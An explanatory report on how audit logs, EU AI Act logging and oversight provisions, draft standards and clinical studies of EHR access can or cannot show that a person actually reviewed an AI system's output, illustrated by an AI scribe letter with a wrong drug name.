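# What deployed AI systems should log so that human oversight can be verified afterwards

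## What would show that a person really oversaw an AI system?

Human oversight of AI means that a person reviews what an AI system produces or does, and can correct or stop it. Hospitals, banks and public offices promise it when they use AI for work in which a mistake could hurt someone. The overseer might be a doctor who checks a drafted letter, a credit officer who reads a drafted loan memo, or an employee who approves the steps of an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by calling tools such as email or databases). It is hard to establish later whether the overseer did the job, because reviewing is mostly reading and thinking. The remaining evidence is often an audit log, in which software automatically records who or what took which action on which item, and when. Hospitals have long experience with such logs, because the electronic health record (EHR) software in which clinicians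 read and write patient records logs what they do there.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI scribe, a tool that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the paperwork. The scribe drafts a letter to a patient's family doctor but replaces the drug the consultant prescribed with one that has a similar name. The consultant signs the letter, the family doctor prescribes the drug it names, and the patient falls seriously ill. Six months later, an investigator asks whether anyone read the draft before it went out. The consultant has signed hundreds of letters since and cannot remember this one. Hospital policy requires clinicians to check every draft, and the log records the consultant's name and the time of the signature.

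The investigator is fictional, but The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a scribe in the English health service that made this kind of swap. In polling of 4,039 adults for Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), 69% said they would feel more comfortable with scribes if the health professional clearly committed to checking the output. Healthwatch, the patient watchdog for England, also heard from several patients who had found errors their clinicians had missed. Those patients came forward themselves, so their accounts can't be used to estimate an error rate, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes.

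A filed document may not show whether anyone reviewed it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties in London who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. Annie, an AI tool that summarises incoming documents for family doctors, had wrongly recorded that he had type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, when he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary also named a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". Staff had to review every document before filing it. A health service representative told Nolan that a staff member had spotted the mistake and begun a corrected version, but then lost track and saved the original by accident. If that is right, somebody did oversee the tool, but the oversight failed when they saved the wrong version. The filed summary would look the same if nobody had read it, but an edit history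 that kept the abandoned corrections could show that someone had.

### What an audit log contains, and why

An entry in a hospital audit log has four ordinary fields: the user, the action, the patient record and the time (Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues, 2022, *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*). *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* includes these four real rows from Epic's electronic health record system, all logged on one morning in 2020:

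| Time | User | Patient | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:27 | B | 2 | Visit navigator template loaded |
| 06:33:11 | B | 2 | Snapshot report viewed |
| 06:34:41 | B | 2 | Chart review: notes |
| 06:36:27 | B | 2 | Chart review: encounter |

The rows show B in patient 2's notes at 06:34:41 and in another part of the chart 106 seconds later. They don't show what B learned from the notes in between, or whether B was looking at the screen. Audit logs capture clicks that display or change patient data, as *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation* explains, so a clinician who thinks for four minutes in front of one page generates no rows during that time.

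The people who required these logs wanted to police access. In the United States, the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, required hospitals to keep them, and hospitals used them to investigate breaches. The four fields are nearly enough for that purpose, because a clerk who opens a neighbour's record without a reason has broken the rules whether or not the clerk reads it. But the consultant was entitled to open the draft, so someone investigating oversight needs to find out what happened next.

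Researchers later began using the logs to study clinical work without an observer in the room, although, as Huilgol and colleagues point out, someone still has to check the results against direct observation. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* counts 53 studies that built their own measures from audit logs in the two and a half years from July 2019, up from 33 in the two and a half years before.

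Lawyers use these logs too, because malpractice cases often depend on whether a physician looked at a particular entry in the chart before acting. Hinshaw's *EMR and E-Discovery Part Two*, a law firm's guide, notes that before electronic records this was largely a question of whom to believe. A log can help settle it by showing, for instance, whether a clinician saw an important note at once or hours after a colleague wrote it, an example from *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hosp.* (2016), the New York Supreme Court, Monroe County, granted a request from a dead patient's estate to compel discovery of the audit trails of her records. Hinshaw's guide also warns that some systems may preserve only the last modification, while others may capture every time someone opened or changed the record, a difference that bears directly on the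 London case.

### Five claims behind "a clinician reviewed it"

The hospital's statement that a clinician reviewed the letter implies five things: the draft was available to the consultant, who opened it, read it, judged it, and was free and able to refuse it. The second, third and fourth each presuppose the one before. The fifth concerns the consultant's circumstances more than any act of review, and it is the hardest to document.

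Availability depends mostly on what the system did. The useful records show when the scribe created the draft, which version reached the consultant's inbox, and what else the consultant could open beside it. The last item matters because a consultant who had the draft but no transcript or medication list could have checked the drug name only from memory. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, describes records that keep the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the model's uncertainty for each output. It rates the practice as still emerging, with no standard format.

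An access entry that links the consultant's account to the draft letter, timed before the signature, is evidence that the consultant opened it. A record of delivery is not enough. Many EHR alerts, for example, go to an inbox without appearing on the screen and stay there until the physician opens them. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* used log data to trace what physicians did after opening them. A signature with no earlier opening would count against the hospital, unless the consultant had read the letter somewhere the log does not cover, such as on paper.

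We can only infer whether the consultant read the draft. The closest evidence is how long the draft stayed on the screen and whether the consultant scrolled to the end. Huilgol and colleagues describe how logged time can be too high when a physician leaves a session open while seeing a patient, and too low when the physician works in several windows at once.

To assess judgement, the investigator would look at what the consultant did with the draft. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists edits, overrides (decisions by the overseer to reject or change the output), acceptance or rejection, explicit ratings and later actions as evidence of how people review AI output. If the consultant corrected a dose but left the wrong drug name two lines above it, the correction would be good evidence that they had engaged with the letter, though it would also raise the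 question of how the drug name got through. An approval without changes is much harder to interpret, because the log entry is the same whether the draft was good or the reviewer was careless.

Even close reading does not guarantee independent judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Beside each image was a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first ten images, which built up trust, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures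 were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often for a commercial product, so the percentages do not transfer to a working clinic. Still, the radiologists had each image in front of them and the task of rating it. A log could have recorded that they opened every image and displayed it for a reasonable time, and this would not have established that they judged it independently.

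Rubber-stamping differs from automation bias in that the reviewer approves something without examining it. Chaturvedi and colleagues call it ceremonial review, and find repeated warnings in the literature that reviewers slide into it when they have too much to do or when the AI's text is fluent enough. Most of the evaluations they found took place under simulated conditions, so how common it is in real workplaces is poorly measured. Rubber-stamping may leave a trace that an investigator can see, such as a draft that the overseer signed without opening, whereas automation bias can leave a record that looks like careful review.

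The person must also have been free to refuse. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and takes it for a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. To override the tool, the clinician must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy, and faces liability if the tool turns out to be right. Accepting the flag may mean needless treatment for the patient, but it spares the clinician that liability. Software can record whether a reject button existed and whether the letter was still unsent when the consultant opened it. A count of past overrides is of limited help, because a department with none may have an excellent tool, or staff who have learned that disagreement is not worth the trouble. To find out which, the investigator would need complaints, staffing records and interviews.

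### The conditions for effective oversight

People who write about what oversight requires have paid the most attention to the fifth claim. In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement is not enough for meaningful oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four conditions: the clinician must know the system, have enough time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge its recommendations, and be able in practice to intervene.

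An event log can provide some evidence of whether a person had the time and ability to intervene. It can show that the consultant signed forty letters in the last half hour of a clinic, or that the system sent the letter before anyone had opened it. It cannot show that the time was enough. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) describes the commentary's time condition as "cognitive space", which is more demanding because a doctor at the end of a night shift may have ten free minutes but little attention left.

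No event log records whether a person had the knowledge and authority to oversee the system. It wouldn't show whether the consultant knew that this scribe tends to confuse similar drug names, and the closest record of that is a training file kept elsewhere. User permissions show who was technically able to reject a draft, but it matters more whether managers at the hospital would have backed a clinician who rejected drafts all afternoon and ran late.

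An investigator also needs a standard to compare the log with. Chaturvedi and colleagues find that the literature repeatedly calls for human oversight without stating who should review, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions settle those points in advance, along with when the review happens and how staff document it. If a hospital has only told its clinicians to "check" drafts, an investigator can't tell whether thirty seconds on the screen was enough.

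### An approval on record, and a review on record

The signature entry in the consultant's case is good evidence that somebody using the consultant's account approved the letter at a certain minute, but it doesn't show what the review consisted of. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether, six months later, the organisation could show what the clinician saw, what confidence score the system displayed, which model version was running, what other information was available, and whether the clinician could still have intervened. Phiri believes that many organisations could produce a record of the override but far fewer could produce the rest. The questions are sound, though the post offers no data for that belief and Phiri has since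 promoted a framework for keeping such records.

Royce Priem replied that what the clinician saw, and whether intervention was possible, can only be recorded at the moment of the decision. A hospital might still recover the model version later from its records of software updates. Another participant, Mototsugu Shiraki, also wants the record to hold the clinician's reasons, including the alternatives considered and what remained uncertain. That would come closest to evidence of judgement, but it would add work to every decision, and busy people fill in mandatory text boxes with whatever the system will accept.

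The minimum for the letter is smaller. The hospital would need the draft as it appeared on the consultant's screen, the signed version for comparison, a list of the source material the consultant opened, and the time the letter was sent. If the scribe overwrites its drafts when a clinician signs, the draft is lost within a second of approval, and the investigator cannot establish whether the text the consultant saw contained the wrong drug.

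## What do laws and standards require to be recorded?

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on AI logging, but it does not clearly require a hospital to keep the draft the consultant saw or any record of how the consultant checked it. A California statute on police reports comes closer, because it requires police to keep the AI's first draft.

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Annex I lists product safety laws, including those on medical devices, and AI in products covered by these laws can also be high-risk. A scribe that only drafts letters may fall into neither group, in which case the logging duties would not apply to it. Where they apply, the Act divides them between the provider, which supplies the system, and the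 deployer, which uses it.

### What a high-risk system must log

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, monitoring it once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Overrides could well be relevant to the third purpose, since a deployer would learn something about a tool from seeing clinicians reject half of its drafts. But for most systems, the article does not list overrides or any other human act among the events to log.

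The EU AI Act lists mandatory log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. These logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The European Commission's *Article 14* page explains that nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

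An investigator could therefore find out who the two verifiers were. The list does not require the log to show what either of them looked at, how long they took, or whether the second already knew the first one's answer, although a "separate" verification depends on that. The names may also be missing, because the duty to log them refers back to the two-person check, which EU or national law can waive as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

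### What the Act requires of overseers

Article 14 mainly regulates design and does not require anyone to record what overseers do. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A provider could meet these requirements even if no overseer ever opened the system's review screen.

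According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This list reflects two of the four conditions in van de Sande's commentary, knowledge and authority. It does not mention time, though "support" might include it. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, and does not require them to document how individual reviews were carried out.

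The closest thing to such a duty covers biometric identification on recorded footage. The deployer must document each use in the police file, and regulators can ask to see it. The same article forbids police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based only on the system's output. To check compliance later, a regulator would need to know what else the officer relied on, and a file that records only the search would not show this.

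### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs under their control. Article 19 of the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets this duty for providers, and Article 26 sets it for deployers. Both require the logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

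The investigator examining the consultant's letter arrived six months after it was signed. By then, a deployer that kept logs for only the minimum period could have started deleting the relevant entries. A hospital might find it hard to defend six months as "appropriate" for a tool whose mistakes can take longer than that to surface, but the Act does not settle the question.

Both articles cover logs that the high-risk AI system itself generates. If a scribe only supplies the text, and the consultant opens and signs it in the EHR, the evidence of review is in the EHR's log. The AI Act's retention rule may not apply to that log, even when the scribe counts as high-risk.

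### When the duties start

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them on 8 July because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. The new dates are:

| High-risk system | Start of the logging and oversight duties |
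|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the broad exemption in the third row, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. AI products change often, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on which updates count as significant. The European Commission may also reduce the duties for some Annex I products. By August 2027 it must specify where product safety law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit several of the Act's requirements, including those on logging and oversight.

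*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that, because of the delay, people have a right to an explanation of certain decisions sixteen months before the logs that could support one become compulsory. The right, in Article 86 of the Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. Some guidance on the logs predates the postponement and is outdated. The Article 19 page at artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives August 2026, as does a list of common gaps in deployers' evidence from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, though IAPP warned that the date could change.

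### The draft European logging standard

Because Article 12 leaves open which events to log, much of the detail will come from technical standards. The main one is prEN 18229-1, the logging part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Many providers will probably log little more than the standard requires.

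CEN's public enquiry on the draft ran from 28 May to 20 August 2026. The text can change until publication, which the standards catalogue lists for May 2027, about six months before the first duties start.

The draft concentrates on the machine. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the system's automatic logs, how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system could pass that test even if nobody had read its output. The draft's examples of events include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality. The only clause heading that mentions reviewers is "Natural persons involved in review", which belongs to the requirements for remote biometric identification.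 Another clause covers events that help deployers monitor a system's operation, and overrides would fit there.

Two details in the draft would help an investigator. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which would cover a draft letter that nobody opened before it went out. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must also ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. For the patient who took the wrong drug, that could take much longer than six months.

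An earlier plan covered logging, transparency and human oversight in a single part, and VDE, a German technical association, still uses the title from that plan. Oversight now has its own part. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft of Part 3, came out on 7 August 2026, with comments accepted until 7 October. Records of human review belong to both logging and oversight, so the drafters of each part could leave them to the other, and neither part would cover them.

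CEN's draft also builds on an international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which sets out common logging capabilities and a model for describing events. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text had reached its final draft stage.

### Two readings of the Act

On a narrow reading of the Act, a log of system events is enough. Article 12 supports this reading because it refers to the traceability of the system's "functioning" and requires reviewers' names in the log for only one kind of system. The appliedAI Institute takes a similar view in its guidance. It notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record, and it matches the three purposes to engineering tasks such as finding the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour.

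Compliance tools are starting to make the same assumption. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao et al., 2026) classifies the ways an organisation can fall short of the Act and tests the classification on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems. It lists five logging failures, including missing fields and retention of less than six months, and five oversight failures, including the lack of a working override. None of the ten covers a missing record of how people carried out their reviews. The method found every case of short retention, which only requires comparing two numbers. An organisation that used such a tool could get a clean result and still be unable to show that its reviewers had read anything. The classification is stricter than the Act in one respect, because it treats the operator's identity as a mandatory field for systems in general.

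The broad reading starts from Article 14 and holds that if the law demands effective oversight, someone must be able to show that it took place. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that system logs are not enough for conformity where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation or oversight. It proposes a minimum schema for recording those interactions. Recital 71 of the Act, in an extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lends some support because it calls for records and documentation with the information needed to assess compliance with the relevant requirements, which include human oversight. However, the recital's examples concern the system's design, data and testing, and recitals explain a law but do not create duties.

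*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that a log can satisfy the letter of Article 12 and still be useless as evidence of the oversight that Article 14 describes. The argument relies on a definition under which a record answers a yes-or-no question about particular events only if some procedure can derive the true answer from the record alone in every case the question covers. If two cases can leave the same record but have different true answers, no such procedure exists.

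Suppose a reviewer needs to know whether a consultant could still have stopped a letter. In one hospital, the letter was waiting to go out and the consultant had a reject button. In another, the system had already sent the letter, and the consultant's "signature" only acknowledged that. If both logs record only a name and a signing time, nobody can tell from them which hospital had real oversight. Janssen proposes recording whether the person had authority to intervene at the decision point and how long they had to use it. The record also needs labels linking each event to the relevant legal category, so that a reader can tell that a "sign" event was an approval.

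Janssen presents this condition as necessary but not sufficient, since a record can have the right structure and still be false or incomplete. The condition covers only findings of fact about specific events, not evaluations such as whether the consultant exercised good judgement. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions from a bare log, a log with links between events, or a log with both links and legal labels. The experiment has no results yet, so the case for the condition depends on Janssen's reasoning, which is hard to fault for questions like the one about the letter.

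The Act does not make any such schema compulsory, and Janssen does not claim that it does. The narrow reading better describes what Article 12 obliges providers to build. The broad reading is more convincing as a warning about proof, because a deployer whom a regulator accuses of having no real oversight will need evidence, and a log of model versions and error codes won't help much. In the IAPP piece, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare likewise expects the test to be whether an organisation can show how it used, monitored and logged each system.

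The European Parliament and Council have given the AI Office, the EU-level enforcement body, power to order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents it needs to assess compliance, and to question staff during inspections. A retention order would save a draft that still existed but could not recover one that the scribe had overwritten at signature. The European Commission could prevent some of these losses through the guidelines the Act requires it to issue on applying Articles 12, 14 and 26.

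### Rules in the United States

American hospitals must already log activity in AI tools that handle patient data. The audit-control standard in the HIPAA security rule requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in any information system that contains or uses electronic health information, which would include an AI scribe that stores consultations. But the standard is one sentence long and doesn't list which events or fields to record. A neighbouring provision requires organisations to review audit logs and access reports regularly, but as a security measure. A hospital could comply fully without keeping an AI draft or knowing how long a clinician spent on it.

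California's Senate Bill 524, enacted in 2025, sets much more specific requirements for a narrower subject, official reports that police officers write wholly or partly with AI. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. For as long as the agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies, at a minimum, the person who used AI to create the report and any video or audio footage used to create it.

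If the same rule covered medical letters, the investigator could compare the scribe's draft with the signed version and see that the wrong drug was already in the draft. The AI Act does not plainly guarantee that comparison. The California audit trail still records little about the review itself. It identifies the footage used for the report, but the officer may not have watched that footage before signing. The required minimum also doesn't include when the officer opened the draft or how long they had it open. The signed verification makes the officer answerable for a false statement, which may encourage care, but it is a statement by the person whose care is in question.

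The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, adds a set of voluntary commitments at federal level. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could specify records of human oversight, which outside auditors would have a reason to want. But the commitments apply to companies that develop AI or make its chips, so the accord doesn't require a hospital or bank that uses their products to log anything.

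### Rules that merely require a human

Most of these rules are based on the assumption that a person who can correct an AI system will do so reasonably well. Ben Green (2022) tested that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* by comparing 41 policies with research on how people work with algorithms. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that a human keep the final say, and some require that the human's involvement be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people can do what the policies require. People often defer to wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. Explanations of the algorithm's output do not reliably help.

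Green also concludes that a policy requiring human oversight can make a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt, and leave the overseer to take the blame when the tool fails. He proposes that, before adopting a tool, agencies should have to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works and submit it for public review.

The policies in the comparison concern government algorithms, and the research predates today's AI systems, so the size of the problem may differ for a consultant reading a letter. But the mammogram experiment found a similar problem, with wrong suggestions misleading even very experienced radiologists. Article 14's aim that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias looks modest given that evidence, since a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

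A name and a timestamp are enough to prove compliance with a rule that merely requires a human to be involved. Green's argument implies that a useful record would contain more. To find out whether the human made any difference, an organisation would also need to know what the AI proposed, what the person decided, and which of them turned out to be right, over enough cases to tell skill from luck.

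## Can access records show that a clinician saw the material?

Someone investigating the consultant's letter would probably start with the access records, because a reviewer cannot catch a mistake in a draft they never saw. Researchers studying such records in hospitals find that clinicians leave much of the available material unopened, but the researchers also give good reasons not to treat every unopened item as a missed review.

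### What creates an access event

When a clinician clicks on a note or a test result, the EHR displays it and adds a row to the log. *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson, 2026) describes one such row in an illustrative stroke case. At 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert, an emergency physician opens a scan of the patient's blood vessels. Besides the usual user, patient, action and time, the row may identify the physician's role, the scan and the workstation. It does not show whether the physician opened the scan as part of an ordinary review or because of a lapse in coordination. An analyst has to work that out from the surrounding rows, taking into account how far treatment had got, how ill the patient was and which colleagues had already been in the chart.

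Logs differ in how precisely they identify what a user opened. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) describes a records system called CareWeb, whose log has mainly the four usual fields, with coded actions such as "viewed lab reports". If a patient had several lab reports, the row would not show which one the user opened. Other logs identify the exact note. For an AI draft, the row should also identify the version, because an AI scribe may produce a new draft after the clinician has opened the old one.

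Some log rows come from the software itself rather than from a click. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* points out that a server's response to a request for data can also generate a log event. If an EHR fetched a waiting draft whenever someone opened the patient's chart, an analyst who misread the code could wrongly count the draft as opened.

### Working out what the codes mean

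Hospitals often have no clear key to these codes. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* describes how researchers working with a large medical group in Massachusetts had to build their own. They created simulated patients and triggered alerts about them. A physician opened the alerts and then viewed parts of the simulated charts, while a data manager searched the log for the physician's identifier, the patients' identifiers and the times. Because the researchers knew what the physician had done, they could match each action to its code. They found the code for a delivered alert and used it to identify the time and user for every real alert that someone had opened.

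The researchers warn that sites may use the same field differently, so another hospital would have to repeat at least part of this work. Even a correctly decoded row can leave the purpose of the access unclear. A physician who opens a lab result may be reviewing the chart or answering a message from the patient, and the analyst has to decide which. Only eight of the 102 studies in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* reported validating their measures. An investigator who receives a list of "note views" should therefore ask who decided which codes to count and whether anyone tested that decision.

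It is even harder to work out afterwards what else was waiting for the physician at the time. The Massachusetts logs had no snapshots of each inbox, so the researchers estimated how many messages a physician had when an alert arrived by collecting a year of earlier messages and removing those the physician had already dealt with. A hospital that wants to know later whether a reviewer faced five AI drafts or five hundred would do better to record the length of the queue at the time.

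### Earlier notes at an eye clinic

Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, used access logs to identify which earlier notes clinicians opened for follow-up visits at a university eye clinic in Portland, Oregon. The log recorded the user, the note and the time of each access. They analysed 9,775 visits to 21 ophthalmologists between 2015 and 2017, with one visit per patient. They included notes opened from three days before each visit until three days after staff had closed it in the EHR, which covered preparing for the visit and finishing the paperwork.

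The ophthalmologists opened a median of one earlier note per visit and, on average, 2.6% of the notes available. They opened notes from previous eye clinic visits more than any other type, but they opened none of these in 51.6% of visits and only one such note in 30.2%. They opened the note from the patient's most recent eye visit in 29.9% of visits.

These figures do not establish that half the visits went ahead without the physician knowing the patient's history. Chen and colleagues say their findings do not imply inadequate review or care. Physicians could get much of the same information from summary views, which the log may not fully capture, or from templates that pull chart data into the new note. The data also left out external imaging systems, an important gap in a specialty that relies heavily on pictures of the eye.

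At this clinic, technicians and other staff usually look through the chart for the physician and start the visit note, which the physician then edits. They opened a median of two earlier notes per visit, and in about 70% of visits they opened at least one note from a previous eye visit. Staff alone opened 38.9% of all the notes that clinicians opened, and the physician alone opened 20.1%.

This division of labour may work well, but it affects what a hospital can truthfully claim. A physician who relies on a technician's summary sees what the technician chose to include, and Chen and colleagues think those choices probably affect the physician's decisions. The technician's access events support a claim that the hospital's team reviews the record, but not a claim that the consultant personally checks each AI draft against its sources.

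The percentages come from one clinic's patients with common diagnoses. Ophthalmologists often follow a small set of long-term problems, so they may need old notes less than a family doctor would. The study is more useful as a warning about method, because even a log that recorded the exact note and second of each access couldn't show whether the physician was well informed.

### Alerts addressed to a named physician

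An alert is more like an AI draft than an old note is, because it goes to a particular person who is supposed to consider it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* covers 799 alerts that raised concerns about the medicines of older patients who had just left hospital. The alerts went to 75 primary care physicians in 2010 and 2011. The intended physician opened 627 of them (78.5%), and a colleague or staff member opened the other 172.

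The researchers could trace what happened next for 616 of the alerts that the intended physician opened. In 208 cases, about a third, the physician went straight to the patient's chart. In the rest, the physician moved on to a different patient or notification, or did nothing more in the EHR for five minutes. The alerts in this second group stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds and a mean of 26. When physicians went to the chart, they spent a median of 64 seconds and a mean of 106 on the alert and chart together during the five minutes the researchers tracked.

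| Type of alert | Alerts tracked | Physician went straight to the chart | Median time on alert and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 445 | 28.1% | 17 seconds |
| Recommended a change of medicine | 31 | 54.8% | 51 seconds |
| Recommended a test | 140 | 47.1% | 42 seconds |

The type of alert was the only factor with a statistically significant link to whether physicians looked at the chart immediately; the number of messages waiting in the inbox was not significant. Physicians may have thought that an alert without a recommendation needed no further action, in which case a quick glance would have been reasonable. The researchers had expected more review. Two physicians from the group had vetted the alerts for four months beforehand to remove any that nobody could act on, and they were certain that recipients would review the full medication list.

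By the end of the following day, the intended physician had done something in the patient's record in 538 of the 799 cases, including 100 of the 172 in which someone else had opened the alert. An investigator who checked only whether the intended physician had opened the alert would have counted those 100 as neglected. But physicians have many reasons to open the chart of a patient who has just left hospital, so activity the next day doesn't prove that the alert prompted it. In the 261 cases with no recorded follow-up, the physician may have telephoned the patient, which these logs would not show.

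The researchers had already tested the alerts in a randomised trial and found that they neither increased outpatient visits nor reduced returns to hospital. Judging by the logs, one reason may have been that physicians usually opened an alert, looked at it briefly and moved on. A count of opened alerts alone would have made the system look successful.

### How many notes do other staff open?

In *Use of electronic clinical documentation* (2011), Hripcsak, Vawdrey and colleagues used audit logs from an urban academic medical centre to find out who viewed clinical notes. Users other than the writer never opened about 16% of notes by attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge), 8% of those by residents and 38% of those by nurses. Overall, nobody read 16% of notes, if opening a note counts as reading it. The researchers did not check the logs against direct observation.

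Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, found that a sample of 250 daily notes from two teaching hospitals in Seattle had 4,036 views, an average of 16.1 each. Notes signed before noon were viewed more than those signed in the afternoon, and evening notes were viewed least, although the time of signing made no clear difference to how often nurses viewed them. The two studies are compatible, because the average can be high even if hardly anyone opened some of the notes, and the Seattle viewers included administrators as well as people caring for the patient.

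The two teams also counted views by different people. Payne and colleagues excluded views by physicians on the patient's own team, assuming these were part of writing the note. That makes sense in a study of whether notes communicate anything to other staff, but an audit of AI drafts would need to include those views, since the physician who opens a draft to finish it is the overseer. A "views per note" figure is useful evidence of oversight only if it separates the assigned reviewer's views from everyone else's.

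### Reviews without events, and events without reviews

Access events can mislead an analyst who uses them as a test for review, because a clinician can open material without reviewing it or review it without leaving an event under their own name. The eye clinic is an example of the second problem, and ward rounds are another. In *Assessing EHR use during hospital morning rounds*, observers saw care teams share information from the record aloud and on screen, sometimes just before they entered the patient's room. Only the person logged in would leave an access event, even if several colleagues read the same screen.

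A clinician might also review material in a secure message, for example if a nurse pastes the relevant lines of a draft into a message to the consultant. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* extracted the times at which clinicians sent and read such messages from a different source than the audit log. An investigator who requested only the audit log could miss the exchange.

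The opposite mistake is to treat a logged event as proof of a review that did not take place. The clinician may have opened the item by accident or glanced at it while distracted, or someone else may have used the account. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* reports interviews at a hospital where policy forbade staff to share login details. Most interviewees denied sharing them and the researchers never saw it happen, but five members of the support team acknowledged that it did. One physician imagined a busy doctor being phoned to ask whether a patient may have a medicine, and telling the caller to "just fix it". If the caller then used the doctor's login, the log would show the doctor working in the record.

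A shared screen can produce both mistakes at once. Suppose a junior doctor logs in on a ward round and displays an AI summary, then turns to talk to the patient while the consultant reads it. The log records an access by the junior doctor and none by the consultant. None of these studies measured how often such mismatches occur, so investigators have no general error rate to apply to a log.

Access records can miss material a clinician read or show access to material the clinician didn't read, and which error does more harm depends on what the log is for. A manager who disciplines a clinician over a missing event may punish someone who read the material by another route. When a hospital reports the share of AI drafts its clinicians opened, accidental clicks and borrowed logins raise the figure and make oversight look better than it was.

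### When a missing event is strong evidence

A missing access event is most informative when the log covers every route by which the clinician could have seen the item. The log used by Nestor, Fedotov and colleagues (2021) in *An electronic health record (EHR) log analysis shows limited clinician engagement* came close to such coverage. A research programme had placed genetic test results for 1,071 people in the records of a New York medical centre, although the clinicians treating them had not asked for the tests. Clinicians could reach the results through a website, the hospital's EHR or the university's EHR, and the log captured all three.

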